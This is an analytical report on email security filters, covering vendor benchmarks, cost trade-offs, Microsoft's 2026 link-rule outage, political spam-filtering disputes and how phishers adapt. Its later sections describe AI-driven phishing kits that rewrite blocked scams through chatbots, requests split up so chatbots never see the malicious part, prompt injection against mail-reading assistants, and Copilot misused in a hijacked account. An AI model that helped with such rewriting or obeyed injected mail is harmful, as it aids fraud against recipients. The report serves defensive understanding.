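Links need a different approach because the page behind a link can change. An attacker can send a link to a harmless page, wait until the email has passed the filter, and then replace the page with a false login form. If the filter rewrites the link, it can check it when the recipient clicks. If the check finds nothing, the page opens after a barely noticeable delay. Otherwise the recipient sees a warning page, and the organisation decides whether to include a button to continue. A false alarm therefore blocks only one page, perhaps only until the recipient presses the button. Microsoft also checks links at the time of the click in Teams, its workplace chat program.

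The Berkeley detector also raised its alerts at the click, but it sent them to the security team. Ho and colleagues estimated how many warnings employees would see if the detector sent them to a warning page instead. They took the 12,310 most suspicious clicks in the test period, an average of ten a day, and counted the alerts for each recipient's address. The median was two, and over 95% of recipients had fewer than ten. The test period lasted 1,232 days, which is closer to three and a half years than the "nearly four years" given in the paper's main text. The count includes only recipients with at least one alert, so the median for the whole staff would probably be lower.

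That is a small burden, but nearly all the warnings would be wrong. With roughly 700 alerts for each campaign found, an employee who saw two warning pages in three and a half years would very probably never see a correct one. Employees could dismiss most false alarms at a glance, as the laboratory's analysts did, but they might dismiss a correct warning just as quickly.

A warning page can still come in time after an employee clicks a link, because the click alone does not give away a password. In ten of the 19 known campaigns, the employee reached the false login page but did not enter a password, while the other nine campaigns succeeded. Ho and colleagues did not test whether a warning page would have prevented those thefts, and left the design of effective warnings to later research.

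### Warning banners

A banner is a short notice shown above an email, such as a note that the sender is outside the organisation or that the recipient has not had mail from this address before. It does not delay the email, and nobody has to release it. It is also one of the few measures that can help with an email that contains only text.

If the filter puts a banner on the supplier's invoice, Joe may phone to confirm the bank details, which takes five minutes and is sensible anyway. One mistaken banner therefore does little harm. Many of them are a problem, and the rules that trigger banners tend to be broad. At the Berkeley laboratory, 1.35 million emails paired a familiar name with a new address. Putting a banner on each would have meant roughly a hundred times the estimated number of warning pages. There would have been about 70,000 banners for every spear-phishing campaign that anyone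 identified, so an employee who ignored them all would almost always have been right.

A banner also works only if it changes what the reader does. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden changed many users' decisions, improving some and worsening others, but it responded to the conversation as it developed. A banner usually has the same wording every time, and the reader has seen it on hundreds of harmless emails, so its effect is probably much smaller.

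### Removal after delivery

A filter may identify an email as malicious only after delivering it, for instance when the same attachment turns out to be malware elsewhere. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes emails that have already arrived, looking back over the last 48 hours. It moves phishing and malware whether or not the recipient has read the email, but spam only if it is unread. Microsoft does not notify the recipient, so Joe might read the supplier's invoice in the morning and find it gone in the afternoon.

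As the table above shows, the invoice may then be in the junk folder, where Joe can find it, or in quarantine. If an administrator reports the mistake to Microsoft, the resulting exception expires 45 days after it is last used. An organisation can also switch off much of this protection by accident. The purge does not move phishing emails if the organisation's policy is to mark them in the subject line instead, and lists of approved senders may also override the purge.

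In the summer of 2026, Microsoft extended the purge to the Deleted Items folder, where an email can still do harm if someone goes back to it. The change covers emails that users have deleted or reported as phishing, and those that Outlook moved there after the user accepted a calendar invitation.

BEC-Guard also acts after delivery, but much sooner. Cidon and colleagues report that it moves the vast majority of the emails it quarantines before the user's phone or computer has downloaded them, so the user never sees them.

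A filter is therefore fast enough if its verdict comes before the action that does the harm, even if the message has already been delivered. With a false login page, that action may come seconds after the click. With "Jane's" request, Joe might not start the transfer for hours, so even a slow removal could help. A prompt injection may leave no time if an assistant reads new mail automatically. *Seeing the Full Picture*, from the security company Proofpoint, argues that blocking before delivery is the only way to contain attacks on such assistants. That seems right for assistants that act on each email as it arrives, but less so for those that open the mailbox only when the user asks.

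A filter connected to the mailbox acts later than a gateway but has more evidence. A gateway typically cannot see emails between colleagues and has no access to old mail. Cidon and colleagues estimate that it would therefore need several months or more to learn an organisation's habits. BEC-Guard can read up to a year of past mail as soon as a customer connects it, and it works well with only a month. It can also search old mail for attacks it missed after its developers discover a new trick.

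### How vendors count missed threats

A filter's position also determines which attacks its maker can count. Microsoft publishes a quarterly benchmark that compares its own filter, Defender, with competing products. In the June 2026 edition, which covers February to April, Microsoft counts a threat as missed if a filter did not detect it before delivery. Microsoft found that Defender missed 59% fewer high-severity threats per 1,000 users than the best competing gateway.

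The competing gateways filter mail before it reaches Defender, so Microsoft can count the attacks that get through but not those the gateways block. Its figures therefore do not show what share of attacks each gateway caught. They also compare different organisations, and those that pay for an extra gateway may attract more attacks. Any attack that neither the gateway nor Microsoft ever recognises is missing from the figures.

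The definition of a miss has also changed. In the first edition, from July 2025, Microsoft counted threats removed shortly after delivery as misses for Defender but not for gateways. *Clarity in complexity*, from December 2025, kept this exception for gateways, and *From transparency to action*, from March 2026, dropped it. The new rule treats both sides alike, but it can only raise the gateways' miss totals or leave them unchanged, so Microsoft's statement that the gap has stayed consistent for a year rests on two different measures.

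Microsoft separately assesses add-on products, which usually examine mail after Defender has filtered it. It credits an add-on with a catch when the add-on moves an email to another folder. By this measure, add-ons improved the filtering of promotional mail by an average of 16.85% and of malicious mail by only 0.13%.

Check Point objects in *Prevention Before the Inbox* that this method leaves out most of what its product does. Its filter connects to the mailbox as an add-on does, but holds each email on the way in and quarantines malicious ones before delivery, so there is nothing left to move. Microsoft's own account of its method supports the objection, since a product can move only what has already arrived. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how well Check Point's filter works, though the objection does not show that the filter is good. As evidence of quality, Check Point cites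 a December 2025 rating by the research firm Gartner, which placed it first of 14 vendors for core email protection, with 3.49 points. Microsoft tied for eighth with 3.15.

In June, Microsoft reported that Defender removed an average of 96% of the malicious emails that had reached the inbox, up from 70.8% in March and 45% in December. The total must include only emails that Defender or the add-ons removed, because their shares add up to exactly 100% in the December and March editions. The percentages leave out malicious emails that stayed in the inbox, so they are not detection rates. Defender's share would also rise if the add-ons removed less.

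Proofpoint, which sells a gateway, gets very different results. It compared its detections with those of other filters at 696 organisations between July 2025 and April 2026, counting as a miss any threat that it detected and the other filter let through. At the median organisation, Microsoft missed 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint blocked. Microsoft missed 408 advanced threats a year per 1,000 users, more than Cisco (238) and Trend Micro (320) but fewer than Mimecast (455), Barracuda (494) and Google (505). Of the threats that Microsoft missed, 70.5% were phishing and 5.4% were business email compromise.

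If each user receives 100 emails a day, 408 misses amount to about one in 90,000 emails. Proofpoint puts its own miss rate at roughly one in 5 million, but it can count only the misses it has learned about. The organisations had also agreed to a trial of Proofpoint's product, so some may have been unhappy with their existing filter.

Proofpoint gives two conflicting descriptions of its 41.7-minute figure. In one place it is the median time Microsoft took to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, and in another it is the time threats spent in the mailbox before Proofpoint identified them as malicious. Proofpoint also concludes that Microsoft's purge would not have removed these threats, but that does not follow, because the purge can act for 48 hours. Still, 42 minutes is long enough for many people to read an email and click.

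All three companies sell filters, and Microsoft and Proofpoint could both report honest figures and still disagree. If 100 attacks arrive, and one filter detects numbers 1 to 90 while the other detects numbers 11 to 100, the two filters are equally good. But each maker finds that its competitor's filter missed ten attacks, and knows of none that its own missed.

Proofpoint itself advises customers not to believe a vendor's comparison, and to run their own trial of both filters on the same mail over the same period. Even then, someone other than the vendors has to decide which emails were attacks. Virus Bulletin (2026), an independent tester, measures how much mail an add-on catches that Microsoft's basic filter lets through. But its tests leave out Defender's additional protection, and only two products, from Coro and Elpha Secure, took part in the first public round. The same two appear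 in Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026), which covers August. Microsoft continued its own series in September with *Latest Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking insights* (Lefferts, 2026).

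## What wrongly held mail costs, and who decides it was wrongly held

Whoever sets a filter's threshold has to weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Let p be the probability that an email is an attack, C1 the cost of holding a genuine email, and C2 the cost of delivering an attack. If Acme holds the email, there is a probability of 1 − p that it is genuine, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C1. If Acme delivers it, the expected cost is p·C2. Holding is cheaper when p·C2 is greater than (1 − p)·C1, which rearranges to

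p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Suppose a wrong hold costs $5, for a phone call and a short delay, and a missed attack costs $50,000. Holding an email is then worthwhile if its probability of being an attack is above 5 / 50,005, or about one in 10,000. If Acme held 10,000 emails with that probability, it would on average stop one attack, which saves $50,000, and delay 9,999 genuine emails, which costs $49,995.

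Acme should hold any email with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. That threshold is very low. Business email compromise makes up about one email in 50,000, so an email crosses the threshold if it is more than five times as likely as average to be an attack, and an urgent tone might be enough to make it so.

### Why real filters hold far less

BEC-Guard's developers did not follow this rule. In their test, the header stage alone caught every known attack and wrongly flagged about 31,700 of 200 million emails. At $5 each, those errors would have cost about $159,000. The content stage removed nearly all of them, but it also let through 3.1% of the 4,221 attacks, or about 131. At $50,000 each, those would have cost about $6.5 million. At these prices, the developers should have left the content stage out.

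They were probably right to include it, partly because $50,000 is the cost of a successful attack, and many recipients don't fall for the attacks they receive. If one recipient in 50 pays, a delivered attack costs $1,000 on average, and the threshold rises to about one in 200. The content stage saves money whenever a delivered attack costs less than about $1,200.

The other reason is that $5 is too low. The rule treats each email separately and assigns the same cost to every wrong hold, but the thousandth of the day costs more than the first because somebody has to deal with them all.

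The Berkeley laboratory's budget of ten alerts a day reflected the time its security staff could spare. Ho and colleagues report that this limit kept the false-positive rate to 0.004%. An analyst cleared a month of alerts in under 15 minutes, spending about four seconds on each, which at $60 an hour is about seven cents of labor per alert.

At seven cents an alert, the laboratory could afford many more, but its staff's attention limited the number of alerts more than their wages did. Even if a missed attack cost only $1,000, an analyst following the rule would review any click with more than about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being an attack. An analyst reviewing clicks at that margin would dismiss alerts for about 17 hours, on average, before meeting a real attack, and would very likely dismiss that one too. The laboratory's actual alerts included about one campaign for every 700 alerts.

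These alerts also did not delay anyone's mail. A wrong hold takes up the recipient's and sender's time, and sometimes an administrator's, and reduces trust in the filter somewhat. Employees who keep finding genuine invoices in quarantine may start to release everything, or ask suppliers to write to their personal accounts. Wrong holds then lead to missed attacks, so the two costs in the formula are no longer separate.

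Errors can also occur together. This does not change the expected number, but it can make each one much harder to correct.

### The Exchange Online failure of February 2026

On 5 February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, began to quarantine legitimate mail because of links in the messages. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives the preliminary cause as an updated link rule meant to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing. According to the notice, the incident ended at 2 p.m. UTC on 12 February, about seven and a half days after it began.

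Touil summarises the preliminary report that Microsoft published the following week. A logic error in a system that detects new password-stealing campaigns had flagged thousands of legitimate web addresses. Other bugs in Microsoft's security software then delayed efforts to undo the change. Microsoft has not disclosed how many users the failure affected. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* adds that the rule held both outgoing and incoming mail, and that most of the people affected did not know.

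Wrongly holding one email usually does little harm because people have other ways to get the message through, but this failure blocked several of them. If a supplier sent Joe Barnes an invoice with a flagged link and heard nothing, a second email with the same link would probably have been held too. A colleague could not pass the link on in Teams, because the rule blocked links there too. Administrators who investigated found alerts about a "potentially malicious URL click", which seemed to confirm that the link was malicious but came from the same error. A phone call would still have worked, but only if someone knew an email was missing.

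Microsoft released the held mail, so most of the damage was probably delay. IBTimes UK suggests that some companies may have missed payment deadlines or lost contracts. A week's delay does no harm to a newsletter but could be expensive if the message is a bid with a closing date, and the filter had no information about which messages were urgent.

An average error rate can hide a failure of this kind. Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails a day and its filter normally holds one genuine email in a million by mistake, or about four a year. If a faulty rule then holds 1% of the company's mail for seven and a half days, that adds 750 errors. If the rule affects one in a hundred of the filter provider's customers, the provider's error rate across all customers for the year is still only about one in 330,000. That rate looks excellent, even though the company had 750 genuine emails held in about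 a week.

This was not the first such failure. Cyber Security News describes an earlier one in which Microsoft's filter flagged safe web addresses because they contained other addresses. The filter also blocked links in email and Teams and set off the same false alerts. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft disables bad spam rule flagging all sent emails as junk* describes a faulty rule that marked outgoing mail as spam and flooded administrators with copies. Capstone Technologies Group, an IT firm, reports in *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* that Outlook and Hotmail have been rejecting legitimate business mail since 5 November 2026, mostly from domains without DMARC.

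Microsoft could test new rules for longer before it applies them everywhere, but new phishing campaigns would get through in the meantime. Microsoft says it is reviewing how it introduces rules for links.

In February, Microsoft, the senders and the recipients all agreed that the links were safe and the filter was wrong. But people do not always agree on whether a filter is wrong to hold mail that is neither forged nor malicious.

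### Campaign emails in the 2020 election

*A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examines how spam filters treated political mail before the 2020 US election. The researchers created 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and subscribed them to mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. The accounts received 318,108 emails from July to November. None of them belonged to a real person. The researchers gave them names and ages that suggested different ethnic groups and generations, but this did not affect the results.

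The researchers left 66 of the email accounts untouched. In the untouched Gmail accounts, 67.6% of Republican emails went to spam, compared with 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked more Democratic emails as spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%). Yahoo also marked more Democratic emails as spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

The paper's summary of its results describes the Gmail gap as 59.3% more Republican emails marked as spam. WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, repeats the figure as 59% in *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down*. The figure is the difference in percentage points, but the Republican rate was about eight times the Democratic rate.

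The figures also depend on what counts as spam. Iqbal and colleagues note that earlier researchers defined it as unsolicited mail, whereas Google defines it as mail that the user does not want. By the first definition, none of the 318,108 emails was spam, since the accounts had subscribed to all of them, and every one that landed in a spam folder was an error. Outlook was then by far the worst of the three filters, making this error with about 86% of the emails, compared with 38% for Gmail, when the two parties are given equal weight. Google's definition gives no clear answer, because the untouched accounts had no owner to want the mail or not. In the filter's records, each account would have looked like that of a person who received about 20 campaign emails a day for five months and never opened one.

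A disputed false positive is a held message about which people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the filter made a mistake. A phone call can settle whether a supplier really sent Joe an invoice, but not whether Gmail should have put a subscriber's fortieth fundraising appeal of the month in the spam folder. Anyone calculating a false-positive rate for such mail must therefore first take a side in the dispute.

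### Did Gmail's filter respond to party?

Unequal treatment might be wrong even if nobody can say which individual emails were misclassified. Iqbal and colleagues point out that, in the ideal test, both parties would send the same emails. They could not arrange that, so they used propensity score matching. A statistical model estimated the probability that an email came from a Republican, based on the email's features. They then paired each Republican email with a Democratic one that had nearly the same probability, discarded those without a good match, and compared how often Gmail marked the two groups as spam.

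They first matched emails on ten features of format, such as length, readability, capital letters and the number of links. They then made six more comparisons using words typical of particular topics, such as fundraising or political issues. The Gmail gap stayed above 40 percentage points in every comparison. It narrowed most in those for political issues and for campaigns and events, by about 16 and 17 points. Gmail had marked nearly all the Republican emails about "radical left", Lindsey Graham or South Carolina as spam, and there were few Democratic emails on these topics to pair with them.

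So neither format nor topic explains most of the gap, though the researchers never matched on both at once. The more serious omission is the sender's history, which filters weigh heavily. The researchers knew only the network address of each sender's mail server, and they left it out because over 80% of each party's mail came through four large marketing companies, two of which differed between the parties. More importantly, a server's address doesn't show how a campaign collected its mailing list or how many recipients complained.

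Iqbal and colleagues conclude that political affiliation appears to play some role in the filter's decisions. Their results would fit equally well with a filter that has no information about party but responds to sending habits that differ between the parties. They partly recognise this, suggesting that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign emails as spam, and they say they have no reason to believe the companies deliberately tried to influence voters. In weeks when a party sent more mail, Gmail tended to mark a larger share of it as spam, and the correlation was almost the same for Democrats (0.45) as for Republicans (0.44). This favours an innocent explanation, since a filter that reacts to volume would produce the same pattern. But volume alone is unlikely to explain a spam rate of 67.6% for one party and 8.2% for the other.

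### Whether users can correct the filter

The remaining 36 accounts tested the effect of feedback. On each service, the researchers read every email in four accounts, moved everything from the inbox to spam in another four, and moved everything from spam to the inbox in the last four. They did the reading daily and the moving every five days. Reading had almost no effect. In Gmail, five rounds of moving emails had a large one:

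| What the researchers did in Gmail | Democratic emails marked as spam | Republican emails marked as spam | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| Moved all inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| Moved all spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 |

Both kinds of feedback narrowed the gap, partly because rates close to 0% or 100% leave little room for a gap. Outlook's filtering hardly changed when the researchers moved emails from spam to the inbox. WinRed reports that Republican staff repeatedly moved their own candidates' emails to the inbox and that Gmail kept filtering them. This conflicts with the table, but Gmail may have changed since 2020, and few people move every email as the researchers did.

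A disputed filtering error matters less if users can correct it, because each recipient can decide whether the email belonged in spam. But Iqbal and colleagues note that people seldom open their spam folders, so voters are unlikely to find and recover a candidate's email that was filtered there.

### The complaint and the lawsuit

Three Republican committees took the results to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign-finance law. They wrote in their complaint that the answer to whether the services showed political bias was "a resounding 'yes'". Republicans argued that Google's filtering amounted to a contribution to the Democrats (Krebs on Security, 2025). The commission dismissed the complaint in 2023, in what Axios' *Scoop* describes as a bipartisan decision.

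The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent the RNC's emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. In 2023 a federal judge, Daniel Calabretta, called it a "close case" but found that the RNC had not adequately alleged bad faith. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes him calling the RNC's claims "pure speculation".

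In the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), three appeal judges upheld the dismissal of the case. They reasoned that Google provides filtering as a service to its users, and the RNC had said it was not a user. A legal duty towards senders would also risk deterring useful spam filtering, and the judges gave this more weight than the limited harm the RNC had described. They did not decide whether the filter was biased, and their ruling is non-precedential.

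The judges' view of whom the filter serves affects the cost rule, because senders bear much of the cost of a wrong hold. Suppose an unwanted appeal costs the recipient five cents' worth of attention, and missing a wanted one costs the recipient the same. If only the recipient's costs count, Gmail should hold any appeal that is more likely than not to be unwanted. Now suppose the campaign also loses an average of 45 cents in donations whenever Gmail holds a wanted appeal. If that loss counts too, the cost of a wrong hold (C1) rises to 50 cents, and Gmail should hold an appeal only if it is more than 91% certain to be unwanted. When the estimated probability is between 50% and 91%, the recipient and the campaign would have reason to disagree about whether to hold the appeal, even if they accepted the same estimate.

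TechFreedom, an advocacy group that supported Google in the appeal, argued that courts are not equipped to second-guess probabilistic filtering. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* goes further, saying all spam filters are "biased" because that is the point of filtering. Every filter does have to prefer some messages to others, but the RNC's complaint was about the grounds for that preference, which can be good or bad. The blog also suggests that Republican emails may simply have resembled spam more, which at least addresses those grounds.

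### WinRed, blocklists and the Federal Trade Commission

While the appeal was pending, the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory ran a nearly ideal test. According to Townhall, a conservative outlet, the firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link, and the version linking to WinRed went to spam with a warning while the version linking to ActBlue, the Democratic platform, went to the inbox.

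If the account is accurate, Gmail reacted to the link, but that does not show that it reacted to the party, because a link's reputation depends on everyone who has used it. Krebs on Security reports data from Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs "spamtraps", email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. No one uses a spamtrap to sign up for anything, so a sender who writes to one has probably bought or harvested addresses. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed emails hit the company's traps nearly four times as often as ActBlue's. The figure is not adjusted for the number of emails each sent, so some of the difference may reflect volume. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, sees the same pattern in his data and says that political content plays no part in his company's decisions.

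WinRed instead blames Google's reliance on blocklists such as SURBL and Spamhaus, which it says had labelled Republican content "pro-Trump political warmongering". If either company listed senders for that reason, the decision was partly about content after all. Even if the blocklists were right about WinRed's traffic, a campaign with a carefully kept mailing list would have its email filtered because of how others on the same platform send theirs. The campaign would consider this a false positive, while the blocklist would consider its rating of the WinRed link correct.

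On 28 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, warned the chief executive of Google's parent company in a letter that partisan treatment of comparable messages might be an unfair or deceptive practice (FTC, 2025). A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Ferguson relied on press reports and public comments, and did not announce an investigation. He described the harm as falling on recipients, who expect to hear from candidates they have chosen. This avoids the RNC's difficulty in court, because recipients are Gmail's users.

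Google replied that its filters use objective signals, such as whether people mark an email as spam, and that these apply "equally to all senders, regardless of political ideology", Axios reports. But Ferguson was asking whether similar messages fare equally well, and the results can be very unequal even if every sender faces the same test.

*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports an estimate of the donations lost to filtering. Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, of the Universities of Iowa and Alabama, compared first-time donations through WinRed with normal levels. Between 30 June and 15 September 2025, the day Google stopped using one popular blocklist, donations from people using Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo fell by 75%. Earlier, from February to April, those from Outlook users alone fell by 83%. Ellis and Powell put the total loss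 at 142,126 donations, worth $117 million.

This comes to about $823 for each missing donation. That seems high for a first gift, so the estimate may include later gifts from the same donors. The result also depends on what donations would have been without the filtering, which may not have begun on 30 June, the date Targeted Victory first alerted Google. Even so, a 75% fall is hard to dismiss. For comparison, the three main Republican committees raised $377 million in 2025.

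Perhaps not all of the $117 million belongs in C1. The campaigns lost that money, but the would-be donors kept it. Some would have been glad to give, and others might have regretted it. If the blocklist's assessment of WinRed's mailing practices was correct, part of the loss came from a filter working as intended. The decline at Outlook also makes a political motive at Google a poor explanation of the whole pattern, especially as Outlook had favoured Republican mail in 2020.

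The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* concedes for the sake of argument that the filtering was legitimate, but objects that a few companies hold a great deal of unaccountable power over political communication. The failure of Microsoft's link rule illustrates the same concentration in a nonpolitical case. When a few filters handle most of a country's mail, a mistaken or contestable rule affects a great many people at once, and senders can't choose a different filter.

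### Google's programme for political senders

Google's latest response gives recipients a larger say in what counts as an error. Google had tried something similar before, in a trial that ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to its *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Gmail asked users whether they wanted to keep receiving a campaign's emails, and Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter* explains that the emails would continue unless the user opted out. Mailgun, a company that sends bulk email, reports that more than 100 committees took part. Google said the RNC, which was suing it over Gmail's spam folder, had not signed up.

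On 17 August 2026 Google announced a new version, to start on 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) sets out the terms. Senders must register with the FEC or a state or local election authority, and the nonprofit Campaign Verify checks their identity. They must also keep the share of their emails that users mark as spam below 0.3% over 14 days. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* adds that a sender who exceeds the limit risks a seven-day suspension or permanent removal.

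The benefit a campaign gets in return is uncertain. Cocito (2026) says in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, written for the Democratic technology company NGP VAN, that the programme does not bypass the spam filter or guarantee a place in the inbox. The headlines had promised a way round the filter. Mailgun observes that Google's documentation does not clearly explain, in technical terms, what happens to verified mail.

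Strategists disagreed about the programme, though not entirely along party lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Kenneth Pennington, a Democrat, who called it a "VIP lane" that would flood users with unwanted mail. Some Democrats worried about "scam PACs", committees that raise money but spend little of it on campaigns. Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, thought the programme might show whether Republican emails land in spam because of politics or because of a "subpar email program".

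Both parties can at least check a complaint rate, but users can't complain about emails they never see, so a sender whose mail already goes to spam may have a deceptively low rate. Opponents can also inflate the rate. If a campaign sends 10,000 emails in two weeks, 30 opponents could push it to the limit by subscribing and each filing a complaint.

Complaints also measure annoyance better than deception. A recipient who dislikes a candidate may report an email in which every word is true. Iqbal and colleagues matched emails partly by whether the subject line began with "Re:" or "Fwd:". A campaign can add these prefixes to a new email to make it look like part of an existing conversation, and earlier research cited by Iqbal and colleagues lists this as a manipulative tactic in political emails. A recipient who is fooled may open the email and donate, and has no reason to report it.

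## How senders adapt, and what changes when a language model writes the mail

A political campaign that objects to having its mail filtered can complain, register with a programme or go to court, but a phisher can only change the message and try again. An adaptive sender changes messages in response to what the filter blocks. Language models reduce the work each change takes and make it practical to write a different email for every recipient.

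### The adaptation loop

Senders adapt by sending a message, observing what the filter blocks, changing something, and sending again. Suppose an attacker sends Joe Barnes a false invoice and Acme's gateway stops it. The attacker rewrites the text and tries again. If that fails too, the attacker may try a new address, and so on until an invoice gets through or the effort is no longer worthwhile.

The hardest step for attackers is observing what the filter did, because they cannot look into the recipient's mailbox. If a gateway rejects an email, the attacker gets the same error message as a legitimate sender would, but if the email is quarantined, the attacker gets no error message. Attackers can get around this by testing emails on their own mailboxes. SpamGPT, a kit for criminals, automates these tests. According to TechRadar, it sends test messages, immediately checks whether they reached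 the inbox or the spam folder, and monitors replies and bounces. Varonis, a data-security company, puts the kit's price at $5,000.

A test mailbox is an imperfect substitute for Joe's. If both are with the same provider, the general checks on wording and links will probably give the same result. But the test mailbox has no history of mail from Jane Smith or Acme's suppliers, so the attacker cannot use it to learn how a filter with that history would score the message.

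### What senders change, and what it costs them

Wording is the easiest thing for a sender to change. One old trick changes what the filter reads without changing the visible text. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes a campaign that sent up to 2.37 million emails on a weekday and used invisible characters to split the financial words in its lures. A related trick, "text salting", hides large amounts of harmless text in the email to make it look innocent. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda, the company behind BEC-Guard, had identified more than a million such attacks, and that the trick works against both older filters and newer AI-based ones.

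These tricks take almost no effort, but they leave traces, since honest senders have little reason to hide characters inside ordinary words. Rewriting the message avoids those traces, but it used to take a person's time. It can also weaken the message, because if the attacker removes urgent wording to get past the filter, Joe has less reason to hurry.

Changing the apparent sender takes more work, because the attacker has to open an account or register a domain, and the new address has no history. Even so, this is the usual choice. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of real phishing emails, forged the sender's address. In the other 90%, the attackers claimed an identity in the email but wrote from their own accounts or domains. An attacker can also avoid naming any organisation, which leaves a filter no identity to check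 but gives the recipient less reason to trust the email.

The hardest change for senders is to borrow a good reputation, for example by breaking into a real account. The attacker has to get in, and loses the account once its owner notices. An AI assistant can help the attacker do more before then. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a simulated attack in which the intruders used Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, inside a compromised account to work out the organisation's structure and draft an email to the chief executive in the account owner's style. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026) concludes that the assistant gave the attackers no new access but let them use what they had much faster.

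Filter makers respond with the help of users' reports. They can block a reported link or domain immediately, ask a provider to suspend a stolen account, and add the email to the data they use to retrain the classifier. A few reported examples might have helped BEC-Guard recognise the gift-card request it missed. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites earlier work in which training on deliberately altered emails raised a phishing classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.2% to 91.7%.

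Recipients can report phishing emails only after some have got through, and their reports are most useful when many people receive the same text, which is becoming less common. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents, which suggests that attackers were using generative AI to vary them. When the wording varies this much, a report about one lure helps little in recognising the text of the next. It helps more if the emails share a link or a server, which the attacker has to pay to replace.

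### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each rewrite passes the filter with probability m, independently of the others. All n rewrites fail with probability (1 − m)^n, so at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − m)^n.

If the filter stops 98% of rewrites, m is 0.02. With 100 tries, the attacker's chance of getting at least one through is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With 50 tries, it is still 64%. If the filter improves to stop 99%, the chance for 100 tries falls to 63%, but the attacker can get back to 87% by making 200.

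The formula holds only if the attacker can keep trying. If each email has a 2% chance of success and Acme's gateway blocks an address after five rejected emails, the chance of success from that address is only about 10%, and the attacker needs a new address for every five tries. SpamGPT rotates among several mail servers to avoid limits of this kind. Each failure also gives the filter's maker another example to learn from, and the attacker would fail 49 times on average before the first success.

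It also assumes that the rewrites are independent, which is unlikely. A check on the sender's domain gives the same result for all 100 rewrites if they come from the same domain. Suppose that half of all rewrites would pass for 4% of attacks, and none would pass for the other 96% because the filter detects something other than the wording. The average pass rate is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 rewrites passes is only 4%. Using a language model to vary the wording further doesn't make the rewrites more independent in this respect.

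Finally, an attacker gains much more from a success if they can see that the message got through. With feedback, an attacker can find a version that passes after about 50 tests and send it to 10,000 people before the filter's maker reacts. Without feedback, the attacker could send 10,000 different rewrites, and about 200 would arrive. A writer that could predict which messages the filter would pass would not need feedback.

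### TheMailer

*New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 phishing kit that Varonis's researchers studied. Buyers run it on their own servers, and it connects to six chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT. The kit tests scam emails against spam filters, automatically rewrites the blocked ones until they get through, and removes patterns typical of machine writing. SpamGPT had already automated checking whether emails reached the inbox, and TheMailer automates the rewriting too.

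This describes what the kit does, but m is still unknown. Much depends on which filters the kit tests against. Passing a widely available filter on its standard settings is far easier than passing one trained on a year of Acme's own mail. Removing the signs of machine writing helps only against a filter that treats them as suspicious. That would be a poor rule, because many honest people now use models to write their emails.

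*New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* (Maundrill, 2026) describes one of TheMailer's competitors, Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service that includes an "AI Studio".

A kit that depends on commercial chatbots has a weakness, because the companies that run those chatbots receive its requests and could refuse them. But the requests may look harmless. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can ask for a personalised invitation to a real conference and add the false link afterwards. The model then never handles the malicious part, which is the difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor described.

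### A different email for every recipient

The loop fits a message to the filter, and a model can also fit it to the reader. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. The experiment took place inside a university's phishing-awareness training, with about 7,700 participants. Starting with only email addresses, a program searched the web for each one, and language models turned the results into a profile and then into an email for that person. Other participants received generic emails written by people or by a model, or emails that people had tailored by hand.

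| Email | Click rate |
|---|---:|
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Tailored by a model | 10.0% |
| Tailored by people | 24.2% |

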